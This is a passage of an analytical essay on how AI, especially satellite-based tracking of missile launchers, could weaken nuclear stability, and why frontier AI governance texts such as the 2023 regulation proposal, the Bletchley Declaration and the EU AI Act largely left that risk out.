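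A bargain might be possible if the weaker side gave up a weapon it had built out of fear. SIPRI suggests an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, including platforms that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, so that states cannot evade the ban by relabelling them. SIPRI believes no such system is in operation yet, which makes this a good time to act. Russia would presumably have to abandon or substantially alter its Poseidon drone. Since Russia seems to want the drone as insurance against missile defence and a first strike, it would probably ask for limits on those threats in return.

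### Rules for encounters

SIPRI considers blanket bans on military AI unlikely and suggests regulating behaviour instead. Its models are the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for naval encounters between the United States and the Soviet Union, and the two countries' 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities. Its examples of provocative activity are the sonar test of 2023 and China's use of a radar satellite, believed to carry AI processors, to photograph an American naval base in Virginia in May 2024. SIPRI also proposes hotlines for incidents involving AI, particularly between India and Pakistan.

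Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement based on the naval model. States would share information about military systems that use machine learning, especially when they deploy them. If a software fault caused an uncrewed vessel to stray towards a rival's submarine base, the vessel's owner would find it hard to prove that nobody had ordered this. Earlier notice that the vessel was operating in the area and an agreed channel for explaining faults might make the owner's explanation more believable.

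He expects the new agreement to have a modest effect and to work best in peacetime. In his view, the Incidents at Sea Agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict only mildly. States could not be sure how autonomous a particular system was, because autonomy is not directly observable. They would also worry about revealing their capabilities or helping an adversary make its AI more reliable. He therefore thinks the easiest exchanges would concern technology that improves safety without improving performance, like the electronic locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code, though he admits that the AI equivalent is unclear. This distinction may not exist for tracking, since a program that makes fewer mistakes about launchers is also more useful for attacking them.

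An incidents agreement would make some encounters look less like the start of an attack, but it would not by itself change how easily launchers and submarines could be destroyed. To make submarines less vulnerable, it could also include a distance rule, for instance that uncrewed vessels stay out of an agreed area around submarine bases. Satellites and other navies could observe at least some violations by surface vessels, though underwater drones would be much harder to detect. Horowitz suggests building on existing talks between the United States and China about incidents at sea, and the two governments could also discuss an agreement in the dialogue on AI they announced in September 2026. China would have an obvious interest in a distance rule, while the United States would have to decide how much it values being able to follow Chinese submarines from port.

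## What frontier AI rules count as a risk

Frontier AI governance, the rules and commitments for developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, took shape in 2023. It applies mainly to companies, whereas a distance rule or an incidents agreement would apply to armed forces. If it also covered AI's effect on nuclear stability, it might restrict missile tracking, which the pledges between nuclear-armed states do not. The early texts leave out that effect almost entirely, although a few passages come close to addressing it.

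### From a dangerous capability to a developer's duty

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, made an early and detailed proposal. The 24 co-authors worked at universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They wanted to regulate the most capable foundation models, which are models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. Their proposal works as a chain:

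1. A model may have a capability that threatens public safety, possibly without its developer knowing.
2. The developer tests for such capabilities and for how well people can control the model, and outside experts check the results.
3. The results determine what the developer does. It may release the model freely, release it with safeguards or not release it at all.
4. After release, the developer watches for new information and repeats the assessment if necessary.

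Governments would help to set the standards, require developers to report on their work and enforce compliance, perhaps through licences.

Anderljung and colleagues thought foundation models needed this treatment because their abilities can appear unexpectedly, users find ways around safeguards, and models spread quickly. For example, when Meta announced its LLaMA model in February 2023, it gave access only to researchers who applied, but within a week users had posted the model on several websites.

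The chain suits dangers that a tester can find in the model itself. To learn whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, a tester can ask it for that help and have an expert judge the answer. Anderljung and colleagues list such help as one of four examples of a dangerous capability, along with personalised disinformation, very powerful cyberattacks and evading human control. They expect the harm to result from "intentional misuse or accident", two categories that Zwetsloot and Dafoe called incomplete in 2019.

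Some of the people involved knew the nuclear argument well. Shahar Avin, a co-author, had written for SIPRI's Euro-Atlantic volume, and the acknowledgements list Allan Dafoe and Paul Scharre.

### What governments agreed at Bletchley Park

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union met in Britain for the first AI Safety Summit and agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Six of the nine nuclear-armed states took part: Britain, China, France, India, Israel and the United States. These governments could have discussed missile tracking there, but the declaration mentions neither nuclear weapons nor military use.

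Its scope might include a program that finds launchers, because it covers "relevant specific narrow AI" with harmful capabilities as well as general-purpose models. Its list of dangers is more restrictive. The governments expected substantial risks from intentional misuse or from problems in controlling AI, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also recognised that catastrophic harm could be "deliberate or unintentional". A nuclear war that began because a launcher-tracking program frightened a rival would be unintentional, so a strained reading could include it, but nothing suggests that the governments had it in mind.

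Before the summit, the British government narrowed the agenda to misuse and loss of control in its introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). One of its aims was to "combat misuse of models by non-state actors". A defence ministry is a state actor, and it would not regard tracking a rival's launchers as misuse. The government left wider social risks, such as bias and mass automation, to other international processes and national policies. A guest article in UKTN, *UK summit is first step on long road to global AI safety* (2023), had predicted that military questions would be off the agenda if China attended.

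### Two British papers that came closer

For the summit, the British government also published a discussion paper called *Frontier AI*. It sorts the risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. The only weapons it covers under misuse are biological and chemical. It leaves out narrow systems such as the Go program AlphaGo. It mentions military systems once, as something an AI would need to control before it could cause a catastrophe.

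The discussion paper does recognise that incentives can cause harm. It describes developers who neglect safety because they are racing each other, and countries that fail to cooperate because the harm from an unsafe model is spread across the whole world. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the Uber crash to illustrate this influence of structure on AI. But the discussion paper attributes the harm to a model that somebody should have made safer, rather than to one that works as intended.

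A companion paper from the government's science office, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), comes closest to the idea of structural risk. One of its eight categories of future risk is the effect of AI on "external societal, political, and economic systems", which is broad enough to include relations between nuclear powers. The paper also describes five imaginary futures for 2030. In one, most users consider their AI systems technically safe, but the systems still cause unemployment and poverty. The nuclear argument likewise holds that technically safe systems can cause harm. In another future, AI-enabled cyberattacks lead to growing conflict between groups of countries.

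An official could therefore have used this paper to justify studying missile tracking. But the government labelled the paper "not a statement of government policy" and left the broad category out of its focus for the summit.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding law, unlike the Bletchley Declaration. It regulates AI systems according to how people use them and adds duties for providers of general-purpose models.

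Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (*Article 2*, in the online edition of the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The exclusion applies to public and private bodies, so it also covers a contractor that builds a tracker for a ministry. Lawmakers excluded military AI because they considered public international law "the more appropriate legal framework" for it (*Recital 24*, same edition). According to Verfassungsblog, a website on constitutional law, negotiators settled the exclusion in the final stage of their talks, and national security can be hard to tell from ordinary public security.

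The word "exclusively" matters for software with both civilian and military customers. If a company sells farmers, insurers and an army the same program for analysing satellite images, the Act can apply to the civilian uses, but it does not apply where the army uses the program only for defence.

The exclusion refers to AI systems, which the Act treats separately from general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* likewise lists providers of these models among those with obligations and exempts systems designed exclusively for military use. A company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe therefore presumably keeps its duties when one of its customers is an army.

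The strictest of these duties concern "systemic risk". According to the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA (2024), the Act's annexes include criteria for deciding which general-purpose models pose such a risk. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and that significantly affects the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of harm to, among other things, public security or society as a whole. Nuclear war would harm both, but a risk from a narrow tracker does not qualify because it does not come from a general-purpose model.

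The Commission published the Code of Practice in July 2025 to help developers meet these duties. The Code lists four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The list includes nuclear weapons but not nuclear stability. Under the Code, developers should also look for other systemic risks.

| Text | AI it covers | Main risks it names | Military use or nuclear stability |
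|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | Highly capable foundation models | Weapons design, disinformation, cyberattacks, evading control | Not among the examples of dangerous capabilities |
| Bletchley Declaration | General-purpose models and some narrow AI | Misuse and loss of control | Neither |
| *Frontier AI* | General-purpose models | Societal harms, misuse, loss of control | Military systems, once, under loss of control |
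| *Future risks of frontier AI* | General-purpose models | Eight categories, including effects on political systems | Neither is named as a category |
| EU AI Act | Systems by use, and general-purpose models | Harmful uses and systemic risks | Exclusively military systems excluded |

This division of labour is defensible, since Anderljung and colleagues describe their proposal as one part of a broader set of policies, and a regulator that knows how to test chatbots has no special ability to negotiate about submarines. But it works only if somebody else takes up the remaining risks. Governments have begun to do so for autonomous launch by promising human control, but not for tracking.

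### Two meanings of nuclear risk

A regulator could easily mistake a rule about nuclear weapons assistance for a rule about nuclear stability.

Weapons assistance means a model helps somebody make a weapon they could not otherwise have made. The danger depends on who is asking and how much the model adds to what they could find elsewhere. A developer can test the model's answers, train it to refuse and block suspicious users. If these safeguards work, they remove most of the danger from that model.

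Strategic stability concerns governments that mostly have nuclear weapons already and do not need a model to explain how warheads work. The user of a missile tracker is an authorised official doing work that a recognised state considers lawful. A model that refused every question about enriching uranium could still be very good at finding launchers in satellite pictures.

If a model helped a new state to build nuclear weapons, that state's neighbours would face a new nuclear rivalry, and the new arsenal would probably be small and easy to destroy. Preventing models from giving such help is therefore good for stability in the long run, but it does nothing for the confidence of states that already have nuclear weapons.

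The earlier texts deal with nuclear weapons even less than this distinction might suggest. Both Anderljung and colleagues and the British discussion paper discuss how AI could help with biological and chemical weapons. The discussion paper uses the word "nuclear" only when it mentions nuclear engineering as an industry whose safety practices AI developers might copy.

### A launcher tracker that breaks no rule

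Suppose a defence ministry trains an image-recognition program on its own satellite pictures to find missile launchers. The program does this perfectly and can do nothing else. Nobody steals it, and its developer has broken no rule. A rival learns of the program, doubts that its own missiles would survive an attack, and prepares to launch them on warning of one.

The 2023 proposal would not cover the program, because Anderljung and colleagues exclude narrow models even if their capabilities are dangerous. They argue that someone who builds a narrow model for a harmful purpose usually knows what it will do, so existing laws ought to cover the case and courts can assign liability more easily. This makes sense for a company that designs poisons. The ministry also knows exactly what its program is for, but its own government asked for the program and is unlikely to prosecute anyone.

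If a regulator ignored this exclusion and demanded an evaluation, the testers would report that the program found every launcher and raised no false alarms, which most engineers would call an excellent result. To recognise the danger, the testers would also have to look beyond the software and learn where the ministry's missiles were based, how quickly the launchers could move and what the rival's leaders believed.

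The chain would then require the developer to respond. Safeguards against misuse would not help, because every user has permission, and there are no errors to correct. The developer could only withhold the program, but the ministry already has it and wants it for the same capability that alarms the rival.

The Bletchley Declaration includes some narrow AI, so the program might be the kind of system it covers. The program would still have to count as misuse or loss of control, and it is neither. Even if the governments accepted it as a source of unintentional harm, they had promised only to study risks together and develop policies. The AI Act would exclude the program because it is an exclusively military system.

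Adding the word "nuclear" to the rules would not fix their failure to cover the tracker, because the evaluation would still test for danger in the wrong place and the duty to respond would still fall on someone who has done nothing wrong.

### If the ministry uses a general-purpose model

The result changes somewhat if the ministry buys a general-purpose model and adapts it to find launchers. Anderljung and colleagues count a foundation model as frontier AI if someone could adapt it to cause severe harm in a narrow field. The developer would then have a duty to look for that capability.

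The developer could test the model by showing it satellite images of launchers, decoys and ordinary lorries, and measuring how many of each it identified correctly. The developer would need realistic pictures of launchers, which governments often keep secret. It would also have to compare the model with the software that armed forces already use, because a model that performed no better would add little to what a country like the United States can already do. The same model might add a great deal for a poorer country with no such software, provided that country could also obtain the images and had missiles close enough to strike the launchers.

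A high score would still be hard to act on, because much of the same skill is used to count lorries at a border or find vehicles after a flood. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that whether an action is harmful may depend almost entirely on circumstances the developer cannot see. Users could easily evade a rule against recognising launchers by asking for large vehicles with eight axles, and it would be absurd to extend the rule to all vehicles.

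The developer could refuse to supply the ministry, which might then go to a competitor or use a model that anyone can download. The British discussion paper warns that private use of such models would probably go undetected. If several models are good enough, one company's refusal changes little, so the risk is structural by the counterfactual test. If only one company has such a model, its refusal could delay the tracker considerably. That company is in much the same position as a dominant state, and frontier rules could make a real difference.

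Under the AI Act, the adapted system would still be exempt if the ministry used it only for defence. The provider's duties would cover the model it sold. Regulators could argue that launcher tracking was a foreseeable risk to public security and ask the provider to assess it, but they would first have to treat a customer's lawful military work as a source of systemic risk.

Frontier rules are better suited to AI that advises leaders. The British discussion paper describes the risk that people will hand important decisions to AI systems, partly for geopolitical reasons, and rely on them too much because of automation bias. A developer can test, as Jensen and colleagues did, whether its model recommends nuclear threats or changes its answer when asked again. It can then correct the model or warn governments against using it to advise leaders.

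Reporting rules also raise a problem in the tracking case. Anderljung and colleagues want regulators to see what developers are building, so that governments can act before a dangerous model spreads. A report on a model's ability to find launchers would go to the developer's own government, which may be the customer. The rival whose fear causes the danger would not see the report. If the regulator published it, the rival might learn that the tracker was as good as it had feared.

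## Why frontier AI governance did not take up the nuclear argument

The early proposals for governing frontier AI left out missile tracking, although some of the people behind them knew the nuclear argument well. Authors seldom explain why they leave a subject out, so the reasons must mostly be inferred from what people wrote at the time, where they worked and who paid them.

### The two groups had met

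Nuclear specialists and AI specialists were talking to each other by 2017, when AI researchers and AI policy specialists attended RAND's workshops. The contact continued in January 2018, three months before Geist and Lohn published their study, when Allan Dafoe spoke at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, which has long worked on arms control. In the abstract of his talk, *Governing the AI Revolution* (2018), he named strategic instability among the extreme problems that existing or near-term AI might cause.

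Dafoe was more specific in slides for machine-learning researchers. Under "strategic (nuclear) stability" he listed autonomous escalation, automatic nuclear retaliation, and nuclear forces made vulnerable by AI-assisted intelligence, cyberattacks and drones. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world for the possibility*, he said he thought more data, sensors and computing power could reveal most of the world's missile submarines even if AI stopped improving. Later work by Stefanick and Sanchez suggests he was too pessimistic about submarines, but he clearly understood the argument.

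Nuclear specialists also approached people working on AI. In September 2018 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, held a workshop on whether AI would force states to rethink nuclear deterrence by the end of the next decade. According to *Annotated Bibliography for Workshop* (Loss 2018), the organisers wanted technical experts and private companies to take part. In July 2018, Zwetsloot (2018) had compiled a syllabus on AI and international security with a part on deterrence, so newcomers to AI policy could find the older literature.

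Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote their 2019 article on structural risk with institutional support from OpenAI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They thanked Miles Brundage and Jade Leung, among other colleagues, for contributing to its ideas. Four years later, Brundage and Leung helped write the proposal for frontier AI regulation.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who wrote the 2019 study *A Stable Nuclear Future?* with a third researcher, also worked with people at Dafoe's centre. Horowitz helped run a survey of 524 machine-learning researchers, and Scharre wrote an article on preventing an AI catastrophe with Markus Anderljung, first author of the frontier proposal. The two groups had plenty of opportunity to exchange ideas, but they chose to work together on subjects other than the nuclear question.

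### How the subject faded at Oxford

In August 2018, Dafoe's *AI Governance* set out a research agenda for the new field. It listed four sources of catastrophic risk, including great-power war, possibly nuclear. Advanced AI might give one side an extreme advantage from striking first, shift power so quickly that a rival chose to fight while it still could, or speed up a crisis beyond human control. Dafoe cited Geist and Lohn, along with Lieber and Press, for the idea that AI could change "the security of nuclear retaliation".

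In the passage on near-term security, he mentioned autonomous weapons, cyber operations, malware and political influence campaigns, and recommended further reading. He did not mention nuclear stability, though a reader might expect it there. He saw many near-term problems as "lite" versions of later ones, and so as useful practice for governing more powerful AI. He then discussed who would control AI research and how to avoid a race to build advanced AI, using nuclear weapons largely as a historical comparison.

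Dafoe continued to list nuclear stability among his concerns about AI for the next two years. Dafoe (2019) included it in slides as one of four challenges for international security. In 2020, the year of SIPRI's final report, he made it more prominent by putting it first among his examples of how fairly ordinary AI could contribute to an existential catastrophe. He noted that people worried about such catastrophes often focused on superintelligence instead, and he thought this was probably because it offered new, concrete and direct ways for humans to lose power. He wanted a broader field with close ties to social science and policymaking.

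His colleagues also remained aware of the danger. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), by Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett, asked researchers about five scenarios prominent in earlier discussions. One was a war that would not have happened without AI, in which people deliberately used nuclear or other weapons. This definition fits the tracking argument well because it doesn't require AI to do any of the fighting. The respondents disagreed considerably about which scenario was most likely.

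Little of this interest shows in the centre's publications. In 2021 the centre, by then known as GovAI, left Oxford to become an independent non-profit. Ben Garfinkel, its acting director, listed about two dozen publications for that year. None has a title about AI and nuclear stability, though papers on other subjects may discuss it. The staff did have the right skills. Dafoe and Zwetsloot published an experiment on how reputations for resolve work in a crisis, and Dafoe and Jeffrey Ding wrote about how general-purpose technologies change armed forces. Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe also studied the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, but to draw lessons about governing other powerful technologies.

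The nuclear example also changed as other people repeated it. In February 2022 a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk gave an introductory talk, *How could AI governance go wrong*, which used Zwetsloot and Dafoe's three categories and illustrated structural risk with nuclear war. The speaker said such a war could start as Scharre's "flash war", in which two automated defence systems on the Korean border react to each other faster than people can intervene. A flash war requires weapons that act on their own, whereas a tracker can frighten a government into launching missiles even when people control the launch. People who learned about structural risk from this example would probably try to reduce it by changing the automated weapons rather than satellites or missile bases.

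GovAI had grown a good deal by 2023. Its *Annual Report 2023* (2024) counts more than 60 publications and other outputs between January 2023 and March 2024, covering frontier regulation, computing power, audits, open-source models and the economics of AI. Again, no title concerns nuclear stability, and one, *International Governance of Civilian AI*, explicitly limits its scope to civilian uses.

The neglect went beyond one organisation. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (2022), Maas, Matteucci and Cooke found that researchers of global catastrophes had, with few exceptions, paid relatively little attention to military AI. These researchers had studied military technology mostly for analogies, for example to learn whether scientists can keep dangerous discoveries secret. The existing work on military AI dealt mostly with autonomous weapons and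 nuclear weapons, and Maas and his co-authors thought research on how AI might add to nuclear dangers was still at an early stage. They also judged that AI's effects on nuclear weapons had significantly more potential for global catastrophe than swarms of autonomous weapons, which received more public attention.

### No single model to test

Frontier AI governance depends heavily on testing models, but testing a system that tracks missile launchers cannot measure how much a rival fears it. Researchers who want regulators to use their work have good reason to study dangers that a laboratory can measure. GovAI's list fits this explanation, since it includes work on evaluating models for extreme risks, auditing language models and borrowing risk-assessment methods from other industries.

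Untestability explains why rules left out nuclear stability better than it explains why research did. In 2023 GovAI also hired its first staff researcher on the effects of automating work, and it published a study of whether foundation models lead to concentrated markets. Nobody can measure unemployment or monopoly by testing one model either. Since researchers took up several risks of this kind, untestability can be only part of the reason they left out nuclear stability.

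Dafoe's remark of 2020 suggests a weaker version that fits better. People may prefer to focus on dangers with a short chain of causes, even if they can't test for them. Losing a job to a model is a fairly direct effect. In the tracking case, a rival has to react and a crisis has to occur before anyone is harmed.

### Secrecy and the military exemption

Armed forces conceal what their sensors can do, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems built exclusively for military use. A civilian regulator would lack both the information and the legal power to regulate a tracker, so a researcher might reasonably conclude that work on one would achieve nothing. GovAI's paper on international governance has the word "civilian" in its title, which suggests that its authors accepted the same boundary, though this is an inference from the title alone.

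The culture of technology companies may have reinforced the boundary. The Cambridge speaker described Google employees' 2018 protest against the company's role in Project Maven, the Pentagon's video-analysis programme. The protest concerned whether Google should help armed forces at all. Engineers who object to military work are unlikely to build careers studying how it affects a rival's confidence in its missiles.

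Some researchers also chose to keep quiet. Oliver Guest of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises philanthropists, read about the subject in early 2022 and later published his notes as *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood* (2023). He warned that research which spreads the belief that nuclear weapons are vulnerable could be harmful, and he asked knowledgeable people to check the text before he published it. If others had the same worry and published nothing, the field was more interested in the subject than its publications suggest, though outsiders can't tell how often this happened.

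Secrecy did not stop RAND or SIPRI, however, because both based their main studies on open sources and workshops. GovAI also did some work on national security. It advised the American Department of Commerce on export controls for chips, which are partly meant to slow a rival's military progress. A legal exemption limits what a regulator may do, but researchers can still write about the exempt subject. Secrecy and exemptions therefore explain the text of the AI Act much better than they explain GovAI's publications.

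### Different funders and careers

SIPRI's project and Horowitz's study both received money from the Carnegie Corporation, while RAND used donations and its own income. GovAI had different backers. It raised $3.8 million in 2021, and Garfinkel thanked Open Philanthropy, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and several funds connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. By 2024 Open Philanthropy had given GovAI more than any other funder, and GovAI expected a new Open Philanthropy grant to cover most of its expenses for two years.

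How a funder labels a grant can influence what the recipient studies. Open Philanthropy filed its $19,200 grant to GovAI for a research assistant under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". A narrow program that recognises lorries in satellite pictures is not obviously advanced AI, so a young researcher hoping for further support might choose a subject that fits the label more clearly, even if no one at the foundation had objected to nuclear work.

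Researchers also left the subject as their careers changed. Former GovAI fellows went to Britain's AI Safety Institute, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, where knowledge of AI models is more useful than knowledge of missile submarines. Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who had done the most to connect structural risk with nuclear stability, turned to other topics. By 2021 Zwetsloot was publishing on the immigration of AI researchers and on American visa restrictions for Chinese students. Dafoe was working on cooperative AI, which studies how to build systems that find common ground with people and with each other. One of his papers on it led to a $15 million foundation for the subject, and he later joined Google DeepMind. The field was so small that the departure of these two people may be enough to explain why the topic disappeared.

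There are several reasons not to put too much weight on money as an explanation. Dafoe wrote his 2018 agenda partly for philanthropists who prioritised extreme risks, and he included nuclear war on his short list of them. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises wealthy donors in the same movement, published a report on autonomous weapons and military AI in 2022. GovAI's researchers also published in journals that nuclear scholars read, including *Security Studies* and the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in 2021.

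The two subjects stayed separate even though RAND employed researchers on both. Lennart Heim left GovAI to lead work on technical governance at RAND, where Geist and Lohn had written their study. RAND later published a paper on building export-control rules into AI chips, which also appears on GovAI's list. This brought RAND closer to frontier AI governance but did not bring GovAI's agenda closer to missile tracking.

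Rejected grant applications would be the best evidence for or against this explanation. Lack of funding would matter a great deal if funders had repeatedly turned down researchers who wanted to study AI and nuclear stability, but funders would not be to blame if they had offered money and found nobody interested.

### Language models

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and according to Garfinkel, policymakers "quite abruptly" woke up to AI the following year. He called 2023 the most consequential year yet for AI governance. GovAI lent staff to the British government, advised it before the summit at Bletchley Park and increased its intake of fellows from 12 to 24. Governments wanted advice on general-purpose models, and they wanted it within months. A researcher who turned to studying missile launchers then would have given up the field's best opportunity so far to influence policy.

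This was surely a strong pressure, but it came too late to be the original cause. The nuclear subject was already missing from the titles GovAI published in 2021, when few politicians had heard of a language model. Language models probably made a return to the subject less likely by taking up the time of people who might have worked on it.

The risks from the new models were also easier for governments to address, because the developers were a handful of companies that governments could invite to a summit. To limit missile tracking, a government would have had to begin with its own armed forces.

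### A choice of priorities

AI governance researchers may also have considered the nuclear risk and decided not to study it, either because they thought it was small or because others were already working on it.

There is fairly good evidence that the division of labour was deliberate. Dafoe advised readers of his agenda to choose questions that were important, tractable and neglected, and he thought questions outside the interests of traditional research communities were more likely to be neglected. Nuclear deterrence has had a research community since the 1950s. Dafoe does not apply the rule to nuclear stability, but a reader who did would probably have chosen another subject. Guest made the point directly, though only about the debate over whether deterrence prevents nuclear war, which he thought was so crowded that a newcomer would find it difficult to make a major contribution.

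There is less evidence that researchers thought the risk small. Guest guessed that narrow AI made nuclear war over the next 30 years about 30 per cent more likely in relative terms, and he attributed roughly 45 per cent of that increase to weaker second-strike capabilities. If the chance of nuclear war over that period would otherwise be 10 per cent, AI would raise it to 13 per cent. Weaker second-strike capabilities would account for about 1.4 of the three extra points, which is a large increase in the risk of an event that could kill many millions of people.

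Guest said these figures conveyed his own views and had no formal model behind them, and Rethink Priorities did not treat them as a research finding. He also listed several reasons for doubt. One was that the United States had reportedly tracked Soviet submarines for much of the Cold War without anyone launching a nuclear strike, although this single case cannot show that a future rivalry would also avoid one.

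The estimate also assumes that no transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, arrives in those 30 years. A researcher who thought such AI had an even chance of arriving would apply the estimate to only half of the possible futures. If they also put the chance of losing control of advanced AI at 10 per cent, they would have a sensible reason to work on loss of control first. At 1 per cent, the comparison would be much closer. A researcher could therefore choose to work on loss of control because of their beliefs about advanced AI, without thinking the nuclear argument was weak.

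Maas and his co-authors describe a field that had hardly examined whether existing military AI could cause a catastrophe, which is a reason to doubt that many people consciously chose to set the nuclear argument aside. Guest, who had read the literature, said in 2023 that he was very unlikely to continue, but he did not explain why, and one researcher's decision is weak evidence of other people's reasons.

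A division of labour and the departure of a few interested people seem to best explain the gap in research, because both were already having an effect by 2021. Language models then made it harder to return to the subject. The need for something a regulator could test and the legal exemption for armed forces mattered more once governments began to write rules. This ordering is an inference from dates and titles, and interviews with the people involved could overturn it.

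Leaving the subject to nuclear specialists was a reasonable way to divide up research, but it worked less well for policy, because the diplomats who took up AI and nuclear weapons negotiated promises of human control and did not address tracking. Dafoe (2022) still argued in *AI Governance* that the field should have an "expansive ambitious scope", but few people applied that advice to nuclear stability.

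### Nuclear stability returns with advanced AI

Nuclear stability came back into the discussion of advanced AI in 2025, largely because more people thought that one country might soon gain an enormous lead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of Scale AI), proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state made an aggressive bid for superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with espionage and cyberattacks and escalating, if necessary, to bombing data centres. Each state would hold back because it expected its rivals to sabotage any such bid.

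The mechanism differs from that of mutual assured destruction, which the name echoes. A state with a second-strike capability can wait until it has been attacked, but a state that fears a rival's superintelligence has to act before the rival succeeds. It must judge from outside how close the project is, and a mistake could lead it to bomb a harmless data centre in a country with nuclear weapons. Deterrence theorists relied on retaliation, and this is closer to the pre-emption they wanted to avoid.

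RAND also returned to the field from this direction. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, includes the sudden appearance of a decisive "wonder weapon" and general instability between states that race for advanced AI. The paper treats the approach to superintelligence as a security problem, whereas Geist and Lohn, also writing for RAND, had set superintelligence aside in 2018 as an extreme future in which nuclear strategy would hardly matter.

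Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman used a similar fear to argue against racing for superintelligence at all. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out that a government enters this race because it expects a decisive military advantage. If that expectation is right, its rivals will see the project as a threat to their survival and may attack to stop it. The belief that justifies the race is therefore also a reason to expect a war between great powers. The argument is good against anyone who holds that belief, but a government that expects only a modest advantage from AI can ignore it.

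Other researchers looked for ways to reassure a rival. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Onni Aarne and James Petrie discussed AI chips with a secure component that could enforce agreed rules and prove that the owner was following them. They listed strategic stability as a possible use. Some participants in RAND's San Francisco workshop had hoped for a control regime based on chip factories, and this proposal makes that idea more technically specific.

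Such chips would ease the fear of a decisive lead more than the fear that missile launchers could be tracked. Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of advanced chips in a few data centres, so a rule attached to the chips could cover most of the activity that worries a rival. A program that recognises launchers can run on far less hardware, including chips made before any agreement. Even with a perfect guarantee about data centres, Chinese planners would learn little about what American analysts were doing with their satellite pictures.

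Two interviews on the 80,000 Hours podcast show the change. In Dafoe's, the danger to missile submarines came from more sensors and data, and required no better AI than already existed. When Winter-Levy and Lalwani discussed nuclear deterrence in November 2025, the host pressed them on what would happen if AI progress accelerated very fast. Pimpale's 2026 argument also depends on a large gap in capability between two states.

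This newer work keeps an important part of the original argument, that a government may act on its fear of a rival's technology even if the fear is mistaken, but mostly replaces the rest. Geist and Lohn's argument required only a tracking program good enough to cause doubt, and it concerned a state whose missiles already looked vulnerable. In the newer version, even a state with very secure submarines may feel threatened, because it cannot know what a superintelligent opponent could do. The proposed remedies therefore change from keeping missiles away from launchers to monitoring data centres and slowing the AI race.

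The argument that replaced the nuclear one was already present in Dafoe's 2018 agenda, which warned that advanced AI could tempt a great power into a preventive war through "extreme first-strike advantages" and shifts in power. AI governance had its own version of the nuclear danger from the start, which returned once advanced AI seemed close. This version is of little use to India and Pakistan. Neither is likely to build superintelligence first, but both could buy better satellite images and software to search them.
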